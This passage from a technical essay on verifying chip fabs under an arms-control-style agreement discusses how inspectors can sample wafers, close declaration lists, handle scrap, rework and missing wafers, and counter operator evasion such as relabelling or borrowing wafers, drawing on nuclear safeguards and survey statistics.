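| Scrapped wafers | Unchanged | The operator keeps the pieces until after the draw |
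| Lots that change product | Whichever of the old and new strata has the higher rate | The operator declares the change before the next exposure |

A fab runs qualification lots to show that a machine, process or product is ready. Like engineering lots, they may carry designs that nobody has yet sold, so inspectors often have no finished chip for comparison. They can also be numerous. If engineering lots made up a third of all 3 nm wafers in the example fab, there would be 20,000 engineering wafers instead of 1,000, and inspectors would need 115 samples instead of 6.

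An operator has a good commercial reason to ask for urgent lots to be exempt, since customers want them quickly. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) models 2.5% of lots as urgent and lets them go ahead of all the others. In the example fab, that would be 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers, which is five times the goal quantity, so exempting them would be too risky. Inspectors can instead reduce the delay by testing urgent wafers first.

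Some wafers carry designs from several customers, who share the cost of the masks. Such a wafer may hold mostly small dies and a few large ones, so a die chosen at random from the whole wafer would usually be small. Inspectors should therefore look at the whole wafer and then choose a die at random from each design.

Split and merged lots cause trouble if the sampling frame lists only lots. Business surveys have a similar problem because firms may merge or split after statisticians select them. *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates* (Krapavickaitė, 2022) measures how such changes affect estimated totals. In a fab, inspectors can avoid most of the difficulty by selecting individual wafers, which stay selected whichever carrier they end up in.

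Listing individual wafers also helps with rework and scrap. *Towards a New Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun and Kalir, 2017) describes an older model fab in which some lots are reworked or scrapped whole and others only in part. Rework is too common to justify a separate stratum. In the 2019 model, about a third of lithography steps have rework rates between 0.5% and 2%. If those steps averaged 1.25%, a lot with 44 mask layers would have about a 17% chance of repeating at least one of them.

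Scrap needs more care, because an operator can report a good wafer as broken and then ship it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary notes that a nuclear operator can similarly use unverified discards and transfers to waste to balance its accounts after removing material. Suppose the example fab scraps 2% of its 3 nm wafers (an invented rate), or 820 a quarter, and 400 of those are really accelerator wafers that it has shipped. If inspectors ask to see five random scrapped wafers, there is a 96% chance that the operator can't produce at least one of them. The pieces of a scrapped wafer must be large enough to show its number and part of its pattern.

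A fab sometimes switches a lot to another product partway through production, which it can do while the two products still share the same layers. Sampling such lots at the higher of the two products' rates removes any advantage from relabelling a lot just before the draw.

### When to close the list

A lot spends two to four months in the fab, so inspectors have to decide when its label becomes final and when to draw the sample. If they draw the sample when the lot starts, the operator knows for months which wafers it can use for accelerators without being caught. If they let the operator wait until the lot is finished to declare it, the operator can choose the label after seeing what inspectors have examined.

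Inspectors should therefore require the declaration early and draw the sample late. Nuclear inspectors do something similar at plants that make uranium fuel. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes an approach in which the operator declares each item's contents before knowing whether an inspection will follow, then keeps the item available for an agreed time. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, propose applying this to uranium enrichment plants. The operator would send a daily declaration to a secure "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer, and hold receipts and shipments for a set period.

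Each day, a fab could send the inspectorate a list of the lots it has started, with their process flows, products and masks, and report any later changes. Once a week, inspectors would close the list of wafers that were ready to leave or had become scrap, and immediately draw the sample from it. This weekly list has to include unfinished wafers bound for another fab, because they would otherwise leave without any chance of being sampled.

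The example fab would add about 6,150 wafers to the list each week. A finished wafer would wait half a week on average, which adds little to the production cycle. Waiting until the end of the quarter would mean storing up to 80,000 wafers, which is hardly practical.

Weekly draws bring back the rounding problem. If inspectors rounded up in each of the five strata every week, they would examine 338 wafers a quarter instead of 303. Blocks with empty positions solve this too. Inspectors can divide each week's list into blocks of 174 at 3 nm, 290 at 5 nm and 1,737 on the oldest nodes. The sample would vary from week to week but average about 301 wafers a quarter, and the guarantee would still be 90%.

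### Wafers missing from the list

The simplest way to detect wafers missing from the sampling frame is to balance the fab's wafer count over the quarter. The blank wafers in stock and wafers in progress at the start, plus the blanks delivered, should equal the wafers that leave, are scrapped or remain at the end. Inspectors can check deliveries against the blank suppliers' records. But 400 wafers are only 0.5% of the example fab's quarterly output, and a fab also uses many blanks to test its machines, so the list should include test wafers too.

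Inspectors should also pick carriers at random inside the fab and look up their wafers in the list. If a lot takes one quarter to finish, the example fab has about 3,200 declared lots in progress at any time. Suppose 16 more lots, holding 400 wafers, are missing from the list. Inspectors would have to check about 430 carriers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At a minute per carrier, using a reader that scans the wafer numbers, this would take about seven hours.

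This only works if the operator has too little warning to remove the unlisted carriers. The IAEA glossary describes inspections on random dates and at short notice, which would also suit a fab. It also covers "borrowing", moving material between two plants so that inspectors count it twice. A chipmaker with several fabs could similarly replace selected wafers with genuine phone-processor wafers from another fab. Inspectors should check the selected wafers' numbers against the daily declarations and sometimes visit sister fabs at the same time.

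### When the operator says a wafer is unavailable

When inspectors select a wafer, the operator will sometimes say that it broke, left the fab by mistake or is inside a machine. This may be true, but if inspectors simply choose a replacement, the operator can make the same excuse for every mislabelled wafer they select.

The operator could probably avoid detection by withholding only a few of the wafers selected for inspection. With 400 mislabelled wafers among the other 3 nm products, a sample of 173 contains 2.3 of them on average. If the agreement let the operator withhold up to three selected wafers from that stratum each quarter, the detection probability would fall from 90% to about 20%, so even an allowance of 2% of the sample is far too generous.

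Inspectors should not accept a substitute for a selected wafer. If it is inside a machine, they can wait for the step to finish and watch it come out. If it broke, the operator has to produce the pieces. If it has left the fab, the operator has to bring it back by a fixed deadline, and inspectors can't report a clean result for that stratum until it returns. A wafer that never appears should count as a failed test and lead to a follow-up sample from the same product. Inspectors then cannot claim the 90% guarantee, although the missing wafer doesn't prove that the operator made accelerators.

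### Revising the strata between inspections

The list changes constantly as products come and go and the fab converts machines to newer nodes. *Problems Associated with Designing Sub-Annual Business Surveys*, by Hidiroglou and Srinath, describes the same difficulty in repeated surveys of firms, where "births" and "deaths" keep altering the sampling frame. Inspectors can update the wafer counts every quarter without revealing anything to the operator, who supplied the counts and already knows the formula.

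Revisions based on past results are risky. If inspectors halve the sample from the other 3 nm products after a year of clean inspections, the operator learns that a year of compliance will make later violations in that stratum harder to detect. A clean record may justify less inspection across the whole fab, if the treaty parties accept a lower guarantee, but it should not lower the sampling fraction of one stratum.

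A change in value weight is a better reason to revise the strata, but the timing of the revision matters because lots started under the old rates may still be in the fab. If a weight rises, inspectors should apply the higher sampling rate at once, including to lots in progress, because the operator can no longer change what it has printed on them. If a weight falls, they should wait a full production cycle before lowering the rate. This way, each lot is sampled at the highest rate in force while it was in the fab.

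When a fab starts a new node, inspectors should sample the new family at or above the highest rate already in use until the technical body sets its weight. If a 2 nm wafer turned out to be worth 1.3 reference wafers (an invented figure), inspectors would examine 1 in 134 instead of 1 in 174. This rule should be in place before the first lots start, partly because most of them are engineering lots.
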